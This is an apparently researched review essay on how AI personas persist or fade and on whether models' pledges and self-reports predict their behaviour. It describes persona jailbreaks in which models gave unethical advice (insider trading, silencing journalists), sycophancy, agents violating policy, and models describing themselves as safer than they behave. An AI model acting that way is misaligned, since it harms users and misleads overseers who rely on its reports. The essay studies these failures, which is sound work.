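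The study began by accident, with a personal agent called "Paul" that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 through a version of OpenClaw, the agent software that Yue had used on her inbox. Scheduled messages, called heartbeats, regularly prompted it to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026 its user greeted it on the chat service Discord, and it referred to Paul as someone else and denied having direct access to Discord. When the user pointed out that they were talking on Discord, it seemed to become Paul again.

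The agent lost the persona because of a software fault. The software put Paul's description in the system prompt for the first message of a session but left it out of all later requests, while still sending the history, including Paul's own replies. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats were the cause, but the agent never failed in 46 tests with the description in the system prompt on every turn, including a replay of the original conversation.

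Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault. The description appeared only on the first turn in some sessions and on every turn in others. Each agent received a human message after one to 15 heartbeats. None of the 20 agents that had the description on every turn failed, but 37 of the 40 that had it only on the first turn did. They treated Paul as someone else, failed to recognise the chat channel or replied with the code meant for heartbeats. More heartbeats did not make failure more likely.

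The conversation history alone could sometimes sustain the persona. After a conversation with a person that was full of references to Paul's role, none of 20 agents lost the persona when its description disappeared. The heartbeats gave the agent much less information about the persona. Restoring the description brought Paul back every time Fraile Navarro tried it, in two sets of ten sessions and in a set of five in which the agent had already spoken of Paul as someone else.

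Correcting the agent in conversation was much less effective. The user's original objection restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 cases, and even then most of the agents no longer identified as Paul. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked agents that had apparently recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" One of 18 answered as Paul, and the rest presented themselves as Claude. All 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul, usually adding which model they ran on. Fraile Navarro settled on these categories after the human and model coders disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

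In another test, the greeting did not mention Paul by name. None of the ten agents without the description had any visible problem, and when asked directly, all ten said they were Claude.

These agents behaved acceptably but no longer claimed the persona, a change that a check of behaviour alone would miss. The ADHD personas kept their self-descriptions while their behaviour faded, which a questionnaire would miss. Reading the conversation might not help either, because it does not show that the system prompt is missing. Fraile Navarro links the return to Claude with the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's internal activity associated with its default persona.

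The experiment scored short replies and did not test whether the agents still followed Paul's rules when doing a task. An agent that sees Paul as someone else might not treat Paul's promises as its own. One agent that failed to recover described the messages as a conversation between the user and Paul and "not for me". Whether this affects pledges needs testing on more than one model and more than one software system. OpenClaw's developers have since changed its default to send the persona on every turn.

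### Traces of a persona in unrelated answers

Text can also carry a persona into a new context without mentioning the persona. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Feng and Radmard (2025) prompted a model to act as either a safe adviser or one that gave dangerous advice in one area, such as medicine or finance. After it answered some questions in that role, they asked it nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami, and recorded how likely it was to say yes or no.

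The two personas gave slightly different answers. Feng and Radmard picked the questions that best distinguished them and copied those questions and answers into a new context, without the persona prompt or the advice. For comparison, they used the same questions with random answers. They then measured the probability the model assigned to safe and unsafe advice that the two personas had written.

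With Mistral Small 24B, the unsafe persona's answers made unsafe advice more probable in every area tested. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less consistent, and only answers collected after medical advice had a reliable effect in all areas. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* attributes this to self-consistency, in which a model infers what kind of speaker produced the earlier text and continues in the same way. The new context gave the model no persona to claim, and a human reader could not have told from the text that there had been one.

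The effect on Mistral reversed when the experimenters removed the persona prompt before asking the nonsense questions but left the dangerous advice in place. Radmard suggests that the model may have become defensive after reading advice it had no apparent reason to give. If so, the model carries forward the persona it has inferred from its own replies, which can be the opposite of the persona that produced them.

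Feng and Radmard chose questions that separated the personas well, and they measured probabilities instead of letting the model give advice freely, so replies left over from an ordinary conversation probably have much weaker effects. Still, their result is a reason to be strict about what counts as a fresh session. An experimenter who deletes the argument and the pledge but keeps a few harmless-looking replies may not have removed the influence of what was deleted. If the model then acts as it pledged, those replies could be part of the reason.

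## How deeply a prompted persona reaches into the model

Researchers can look for traces of a persona more directly than Feng and Radmard did, by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A model passes each token through layers, often several dozen, and each layer produces thousands of numbers for that token. Unlike the weights, activations depend on everything in the context window, so a prompt or a pledge can change them.

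Researchers treat each list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They can subtract the average point for ordinary replies from the average for replies in a pirate's voice to get a direction, then measure how far along it any new reply lies. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, to tell two kinds of text apart by their activations. A probe or a direction can pick up information that the model never uses. To check whether the model uses it, researchers can steer the model, which means adding to its activations along a direction while it runs, and see whether its behaviour changes. These methods require access to the model's internals, so most of these experiments used open models that are smaller or older than today's best.

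### A direction for the default assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates a model's default persona from other characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, and asked each role 240 questions under five different prompts. To get the axis, they averaged the activations from replies that fully took on a role, and subtracted this from the average for the default assistant. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant end, and ghosts and bards near the other. The axis closely matches the dimension along which the roles differed most.

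Steering the models along the axis changed their behaviour. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen still gave its name as Qwen, but when it was also steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. Steering towards the assistant end made all three models less likely to produce harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign a persona.

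Lu and colleagues then tracked the models' positions on the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, though Ding and colleagues found drift in far longer coding sessions. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI is conscious. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position, although that message also reflects the conversation so far. If so, a model might return to the assistant end when a user asks it to recommit, and leave again when the user changes the subject.

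In one conversation, a model recovered without making a pledge. A jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker who helps with insider trading, and its position on the axis dropped as it gave unethical advice. The user then asked some ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen gradually moved back to its usual range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions, but when the user next asked about a fake passport, it refused in half the runs and complied in the other half. A normal position on the axis therefore did not guarantee normal behaviour.

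Position also predicted behaviour only moderately in a larger test. The experimenters gave models a role and an unrelated question, then asked something harmful. The second reply was harmful more often when the first lay further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But models playing a demon gave more harmful replies than models playing an angel, even though the two roles lie about equally far from the assistant.

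To keep models near the assistant end, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

new activations = *h* − *v* × min(position of *h* along *v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activations at one layer, *v* is the axis and *τ* is the minimum. If the position along the axis is below *τ*, the formula raises it to *τ* without changing the rest of the activations. Otherwise it changes nothing. The experimenters applied this to every token at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The experimenters used these same tests to choose the settings, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. Still, capping acts on every token the model processes, whereas a pledge is only one part of the text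 that influences the model.

### How much of the assistant remains

A prompted persona may leave much of the default assistant in place. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 4B reply to emotional messages as itself, a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and write stories about other characters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea or style. Strengthening one of these features makes the model validate the user's feelings. That feature was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the assistant and each of the four personas, but in no more than 2.2% of the stories. The personas seem to have added a voice and some themes to the assistant, which may help explain why the models in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' long conversations drifted back towards their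 default persona. The main findings also held on Llama 3.1 8B, another small model.

Other measurements suggest that personas reach much deeper. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the activations of 17 open models with and without various system prompts. Persona prompts noticeably changed about 50% of layers, and safety prompts about 7%. But the Shakespearean actor persona changed 61% of layers and the kindergarten teacher persona 36%, while instructions about format changed 44%, so the measure may largely reflect how unusual the requested style is. The test questions were also general, so safety instructions had little relevance to them, and the low figure for safety prompts doesn't show that a promise to follow safety rules would have no effect when the model received a harmful request.

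### Whether a model treats its character's claims as true

A model that plays Charles Darwin will say that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, as many scientists of Darwin's day believed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether such a role changes how the model represents true and false statements internally. They trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements. They gave models 15 historical personas and compared false statements the character would have believed with false statements the character would have rejected, such as "the Sun orbits the Earth".

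When given a persona in a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B claimed that identity every time. The probe scored claims the character would have believed as somewhat less false than claims it would have rejected, but their scores still fell outside the range for true statements. Ordinary fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers also made little difference.

The experimenters compared this with two heavier kinds of training. Open Character Training teaches a model a written description of a character, partly through the character's reflections on itself. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The experimenters also put a false claim in the model's earlier reply and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

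| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score (0 = typical false statement, 1 = typical true one) | Defended the false claim | Used it in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the persona | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned model faced different claims, many of them about historical atrocities, so the last row is not an exact comparison. The lightly trained personas defended 65% of the true statements that their characters would have accepted, so they did not simply give in to every challenge. They often retracted false statements while staying in character. In an exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues print, the Darwin persona withdrew the claim about the aether, saying "I confess I am no physicist".

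Models were more likely to defend claims with higher truth scores, but the correlation within each persona averaged only 0.21. Open Character Training also produced about as much defence as emergent misalignment with less than half the change in truth score. The probe alone would therefore predict poorly what a model will defend. The probe also concerns facts about the world, whereas a pledge such as "I will ask before deleting" is about conduct. The challenge would be easier to adapt to pledges, since an experimenter could question a pledge and see whether the model keeps to it.

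Telling a model about its own beliefs can have equally shallow effects. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested this by filling the context with documents saying that Qwen3 holds a particular false belief. The model repeated that Qwen3 held the belief but didn't answer as if it were true. Training on about 20,000 such documents had a moderate effect, which was smaller when acting on the belief could harm the user.

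### Probes before and after a change of mind

A model can go along with a user while its activations still represent a different position. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), the model Ministral followed users' stated views on public policy almost perfectly, but a probe was still 88% accurate at identifying the side Ministral itself took, against a baseline of 53%. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents which gave in to a majority still represented their original premise. A model that makes a pledge under pressure may therefore still represent its earlier position, which could affect its later replies.

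Other probes' readings have changed with the model's answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truth probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answer and left the probe unchanged while the user spoke again. Its readings followed whichever answer the model kept. The paper also warns that a probe can learn to do a task itself instead of revealing what the model represents.

Longer conversations can reverse a probe's readings. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from false answers. They then replayed a script in which the model made mystical claims about chakras. The direction's accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% on general facts, but it fell from 78% to zero on questions about chakras, where the direction now marked the false answers as factual.

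When a script had two copies of the model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. A story that was clearly science fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows.

They also added an exchange to the chakra script in which the model criticised its earlier claims. The readings shifted back towards the facts, though less than they had in the argument about consciousness. This self-criticism resembles a recommitment, and shows that a recommitment can coincide with a change inside the model. But if taking the other side of an argument reverses the readings, the user's next request might reverse them again.

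Sturgeon and colleagues' probe had moved much less, possibly because their prompts only assigned a role, while the scripts also contained the model's own replies arguing for the claim. A probe that works in a fresh session can therefore mislead in a long one. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, which would make steering an unreliable way to enforce a pledge.

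### Four models that all claim to be Voldemort

Researchers can check whether a model's stated identity matches its conduct without examining its activations. Berczi and colleagues used four methods to give GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and all four versions gave Voldemort's name when asked who they were. They differed when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. The version with biographical examples in its context refused, a fine-tuned version suggested finding something compromising in the journalists' past, and the version with a system prompt recommended turning the public against them.

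Personascope, the group's test, scores such differences on two scales from 0 to 1. Adoption depth combines five measures of identity, including whether the model claims to be the character, avoids saying it is an AI, and stays in character when told to step out of it. Value drift combines six measures of conduct, including how often the model stops refusing harmful requests and how badly it answers moral questions. For each question, GPT-4.1 judged repeated replies against a written rubric, and the score was the share of replies in the relevant category.

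| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning tied to special tags, with the tags present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with an instruction to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt with only "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The last two rows show that without the instruction to answer in character, the model still claimed the identity strongly, but its values drifted less than a third as much. A pledge about what the model will do might similarly affect its behaviour more than one only about what kind of assistant it is, but that needs testing.

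Across models and personas, no version combined low adoption depth with high value drift. Models that did not take on the identity changed their conduct little, but taking it on did not always lead to a larger change. Value drift only measures movement towards harm, so a model playing Marie Curie scored near zero however fully it took on the role. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly resisted the personas, with an adoption depth of 0.35 as Voldemort with a system prompt, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B.

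The wording of the questions also had a large effect. Models with a persona tied to tags acknowledged playing a role in 95% of cases when the question suggested it, and in 45% when it didn't. Asking a model "You are committed to this now, aren't you?" could similarly make its pledge seem stronger than it is.

### How facts in the context add up to a persona

In February 2026, the Personascope group reported on how much text it takes to bring out a persona. They gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless first-person facts about Hitler's life, such as where he was born, without naming him. The first few facts had little effect, but the share of replies that identified the speaker as Hitler rose steeply at about six facts and was close to 100% by 15. The model's answers to unrelated questions became much worse at around the same point, although none of the facts were political. On a broader set of 38 questions,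 its average alignment score fell less, from about 91 to 74 out of 100. The group regards this mostly as role-play, because models often inferred which persona the user seemed to want.

They also tried to reverse a persona that came from training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same kind of facts, then filled its context with contrary examples in which an AI assistant answered the questions as itself. These examples restored 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five passes.

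The effect of contrary examples also depended on where they appeared. In another model, the persona was tied to special tags and appeared in 60% of replies that had them. Contrary examples with the tags reduced this to zero, but examples without the tags raised it to 72%. A model that recommits in an ordinary chat could likewise keep misbehaving in the setting that triggers the problem.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain the S-shaped curve as a model updating its belief about which persona fits the text:

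log-odds of the persona = *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*) + *am*

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the persona applies to the probability that it doesn't, so zero means an even chance. The starting value *b* comes from training and is strongly negative for a persona the model rarely adopts. *N* is the number of examples in the context, *γ* sets how much they count, and *α* makes each new example count for less than the one before. The last term is for steering, with strength *m* and effect *a*. Converting log-odds to a probability produces the S-shape, because the same evidence changes the probability most when it is near one half.

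Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples of answers from personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out results. But they fitted it to average behaviour, so it describes how often a persona appears across many runs, not what any one run will do. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes a pattern that would fit the same account. A model without a persona prompt gave a character's text low probability at first, and higher probability as it processed more of the text.

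### What this predicts for a recommitment

On this account, a recommitment adds evidence for the original persona, but the evidence for the other one is still in the context. Suppose, using invented figures, that the log-odds of some unwanted behaviour start at −3, a long argument adds 6, a short one adds 3.5, and a recommitment subtracts 2.

| Invented case | Log-odds | Probability of the unwanted conduct |
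|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | −3 | 5% |
| Long argument | 3 | 95% |
| Long argument, then a pledge | 1 | 73% |
| Short argument | 0.5 | 62% |
| Short argument, then a pledge | −1.5 | 18% |

The same pledge lowers the probability by 22 points in one conversation and 44 in the other. Even after the short argument, the model is closer to an even chance than at the start, so a new argument should persuade it more easily than in a fresh session. The account also fits Shnaidman's finding that deleting the argument worked much better than asking the model to ignore it.

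Bigelow and colleagues' main tests used only examples that pointed towards the persona, so applying the formula to a change back goes beyond those tests. The formula also gives recent text no extra weight, whereas Lu and colleagues found that the latest message mattered most. If so, a pledge might strongly affect the next reply but have a much weaker effect a few turns later.

We also can't tell from a pledge's wording how much weight it has. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a summary of the counts, then added new tosses to see how far each model's estimate moved. An ideal reasoner would give the original results the weight of 64 new tosses in either form. These models gave the list the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses and the summary the weight of 9 to 151, and larger models were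 no closer to 64. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the range was 58 to 67 for both forms.

A model could therefore make the same pledge in two runs but need very different amounts of pressure to abandon it in each. A pledge kept only as a line in a summary after compaction may also affect the model's behaviour more or less than it did in the original conversation. To compare these pledges, an experimenter would have to present the same new argument after each one and measure how much the model's behaviour changes.

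## Questionnaires compared with behaviour

Presenting a new argument after every pledge takes many runs, whereas asking a model about itself takes one. Researchers have therefore checked how well a model's self-reports (statements about its own traits, values, intentions or likely behaviour) predict what it does. Nobody had argued with the models in these studies first, so the results bear on recommitments only indirectly. A pledge that follows an argument might predict behaviour less well than an ordinary self-report, because the model may just be going along with the user, or it might predict it better, because a pledge usually concerns a particular act.

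### Broad traits and matched scenarios

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two questionnaires designed for people. One measured the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the other measured self-regulation. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. They played a card game that rewards some risk, paired social groups with good or bad words, rated their confidence in factual answers, and reconsidered moral dilemmas after a user disagreed with them.

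About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual threshold, so the scores had some relation to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that psychologists have found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model that clearly beat chance, with 82% of its links in the same direction as in people.

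The team also told models to be agreeable, and the models' agreeableness scores rose sharply. Agreeable people tend to conform more, but the models gave in to users no more than before. Training models to follow instructions had reduced the variation in their Big Five scores by about 40%, so a model can describe itself very consistently without behaving as it describes.

This may have been an unfair test, because broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questions to the behaviour much more closely. They rewrote statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness to describe the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about putting oneself in someone else's shoes became a recommendation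 that people who are upset should do so. From each statement they generated scenarios in which a user had to choose between an action that fits it and one that goes against it. They compared the self-reports of 25 models with the advice the models gave, using only scenarios on which human raters disagreed, so that no answer was obviously right.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the middle of a rating scale needn't correspond to a rate of 50%. Between 30% and 70% of the human raters also chose the impulsive action in these scenarios, so a model that recommended it 55% of the time was close to the human average. Comparing how the models rank on each measure gives better evidence, because rankings don't depend on either scale's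 midpoint. Self-reports also often failed to predict how the models ranked in behaviour.

### Questions written for language models

Questionnaires written for humans may also cover the wrong things. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits that matter in chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times, and the answers grouped into five stable traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. Three AI judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies.

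People and AI judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings. Guardedness is the most informative trait because people's ratings of it were the most reliable, and its correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as much more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity was also only weakly correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

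For responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts and engages, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's. The difference was statistically significant, but only in a single test with no correction for the number of traits, and self-reports did not track the judges' ratings on the other four. If the difference holds up, it affects many experiments on pledges and personas, because AI judges often score them. Kang and colleagues, for example, used one to grade opening commitments. An AI judge's ratings and a model's self-reports might both reflect the same picture of a good assistant, and so agree with each other more than either agrees with people's ratings.

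The results also depended on the question format. When Contreras asked about the same habits through direct statements and through short multiple-choice scenarios, the models' rankings on the two were unrelated. An evaluator could therefore have got a reassuring answer from one format and a worrying answer from the other.

### Stated values and everyday dilemmas

Models often recommit to a value rather than a personality trait. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about ten values, including security, achievement and benevolence. They then presented dilemmas based on Reddit posts, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. The correlation between the values claimed and the values expressed in choices averaged 0.32 for the models, only slightly lower than the 0.41 for people.

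The values the models expressed in the dilemmas had a correlation of at least 0.99 for every pair of models, whereas some pairs of people had nearly opposite priorities. As with LaPiere's hotels, the models' behaviour varied too little for any questionnaire to predict differences between them.

In a second experiment, Huang, Qin and colleagues told four models to pick the action that best expressed a given value, and the models did so 88.7% of the time on average. When told to answer as a person who strongly held that value, the same models were slightly less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped the most, by 3.9% on average. To get a model to act on a value, asking for the matching action may therefore work slightly better than asking the model to answer as someone who holds the value.

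### The same questions in one conversation or two

Kocielnik and colleagues, a group that included much of the team behind *The Personality Illusion*, considered two explanations for why self-reports had failed to predict behaviour. The questions might have been too general, or the self-report might have had no influence because it was in a different conversation from the task. They varied how specific the questions were and whether the self-report and the task shared a conversation, testing 11 models that included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and several open models.

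Alongside the Big Five questionnaire, the study used one about specific acts, based on the theory of planned behaviour. The Big Five has items about being cautious in general, while the new questionnaire asked whether the model intended "to flip cards carefully" in the card game it was about to play. Each task had two versions of the new questionnaire, covering opposite policies. For sycophancy, one asked about relying on independent judgement and the other about deferring when unsure. The models were not told that a task would follow or that they should act consistently.

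Each model ran under 54 combinations of questionnaire version, system prompt, random seed and temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word). The correlations therefore compare runs of the same model, whereas the human studies compared different people.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on three of the tasks, close to the 0.47 that Armitage and Conner found in people. Including the fourth task, implicit bias, lowered the average to 0.25. The Big Five questions did not predict behaviour. Of 88 tests, three were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those were in the wrong direction. The team then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

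| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Answers, one setting against the other | Behaviour, one setting against the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty: rating confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy: changing an answer when someone disagrees | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking: turning over cards that may carry a penalty | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
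| Implicit bias: pairing social groups with words | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

All the figures are correlations. The last two columns show whether the models gave similar answers and behaved similarly in the two arrangements when their other settings were the same, which helps to separate context priming from a common cause.

On sycophancy, the models gave fairly similar answers in both arrangements, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. The answers matched the behaviour only when they were in the same conversation and could influence it. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it, so the questionnaire worked as a weak instruction. An auditor who asked about sycophancy and tested for it in the same conversation could have concluded that the model was reliable, even though the audit itself had produced the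 good behaviour.

In the implicit bias test, by contrast, the models paired groups and words almost identically whether or not the questionnaire was in context, so the questionnaire can't have caused the pairings. The pairings still correlated with the answers when the two were collected separately, which suggests a common cause. But the models made more stereotyped pairings in runs where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. The team suggests that safety training changes what models say about bias more than it changes their associations.

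Honesty fell in between. Most of its correlation survived and the behaviour was partly stable, which makes it the best example of a self-report that reflects a lasting disposition. Kocielnik and colleagues treat this result as provisional because the two honesty policies were not true opposites, so they could not run one of their checks.

The common cause may lie partly outside the weights. The separate conversations shared a system prompt and a temperature, and a prompt that makes a model more careful could affect both its answers and its actions. Testing a pledge in a fresh session under the same system prompt would leave the same ambiguity. The scoring may also have exaggerated some figures. The team adjusted the sign of each behaviour score to match the policy in the questionnaire, and where behaviour hardly changes, this adjustment can itself create a strong correlation. That might explain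 the correlation of −0.96 between Qwen3 235B's sycophancy scores in the two arrangements, since losing the questionnaire's influence alone should have left them unrelated.

### Which models stayed consistent

Only two of the 11 models had a clearly positive correlation between answers and behaviour across separate conversations. Averaged over the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5's correlation fell from 0.75 within a single conversation to 0.65 across separate ones, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to act against its stated intentions even when they were in the same conversation (−0.53). A model's consistency within one conversation was therefore a poor guide to its consistency across two, and Haiku's result could not be assumed to hold for another model from the same company.

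The team then tried giving the models a more definite identity, using 30 short character descriptions. These made self-reports steadier across conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but made none of the nine inconsistent models consistent. The correlation for honesty dropped from 0.53 to 0.38, and the two models that had been consistent became less so. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' ADHD personas likewise kept their questionnaire scores while the behaviour faded.

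Kocielnik and colleagues still see a use for questionnaires in choosing between models, because models with different self-reports tended to behave differently in their tasks. Contreras found little support for this, as did Taubenfeld and colleagues, and both studies compared more than twice as many models. The results may differ because of the tasks, since all of these correlations depend heavily on what the model is doing. The four tasks were also short, and none involved the long, tool-using work in which an agent might have to keep a promise.

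An operator who only wants good behaviour could use priming by asking an agent, just before a task, how it intends to handle disagreement. To predict the agent's later behaviour without this priming effect, an evaluator needs to ask in one session and test in another.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

A self-report can be accurate without revealing anything about the model that gave it. Suppose a model predicts that it will abandon correct answers more often in philosophy than in arithmetic, and it does. If every other model behaves the same way, the prediction could have come from general knowledge about AI systems. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested for this with nine evaluations of behaviour, including sycophancy, lying under pressure, discrimination and breaking policy while using tools. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each of 12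 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) misbehaved under different conditions, and asked for predictions of those rates.

| Source of the prediction | Given only a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The same model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |
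| Other models' measured behaviour, with no question asked | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The figures are average correlations between predicted and measured rates. Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general, since the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. Each model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with the other models' behaviour at 0.25.

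On sycophancy, Llama 3.3 70B predicted from a description alone that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject. It made the same prediction for a capable AI assistant in general. Because the predictions were identical across subjects, they did not show where the model was more likely to give way, just as Kang and colleagues' uniform commitments did not show which runs would break the rules.

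Other models' behaviour is a demanding comparison, because it works well whenever models behave alike. To see how much room there was for self-knowledge, the experimenters estimated how much of each model's behaviour was its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. The share was about 0.04 for the ability to answer questions correctly, so almost nothing about that ability was specific to the individual model. It reached about 0.97 in the tests of policy violations by agents, yet the models' predictions from a description had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.08 with behaviour in the two sets. Showing the models the exact questions raised these correlations to only 0.11 and 0.22. This may be partly because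 the models saw only how each task began, and a long interaction is hard to predict from its opening.

The models' predictions seemed to add a little information specific to each model. After accounting for other models' behaviour, predictions made with the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the results, while those made from a description added nothing reliable.

Asking a model about itself consistently made the answer more flattering. When models predicted harmful behaviour from a description, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that "I would not" should not reassure anyone. They recommend asking what a capable AI agent would do, which gives an answer that is about as accurate and less biased. This question can't replace a pledge, because nobody can ask AI agents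 in general to commit themselves, but an evaluator could use it as a baseline for the pledge.

Showing a model its own record raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the model's behaviour better from the same record, with a correlation of 0.28. So anyone with logs of an agent's past behaviour will probably learn more by reading them, or having another model read them, than by asking the agent to reflect on them.

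Larger models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate. On four of the evaluations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro than for smaller models, although the margin of error allows for a modest improvement. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour taught it to predict some of that behaviour, but also changed how it behaved, so its predictions partly described its behaviour before the training.

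Models can still have stable habits. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) recorded how 18 models handled 86 everyday tasks and classified their behaviour on 23 points, such as when they ask the user questions and whether they state their assumptions. When asked how to limit a child's tablet use, Claude first asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several. Profiles built from entirely different tasks still identified the models, so the habits were general. Yet the models' descriptions of how they usually behave matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 points.

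### Stated preferences that do predict choices

Blandfort and Pawar also cite several studies in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour. One of the clearest is the UK AI Security Institute's *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between the entities in every possible pair from a set of 72, and ranked the entities by how often each model preferred them. In separate queries, they asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The preference and donation rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

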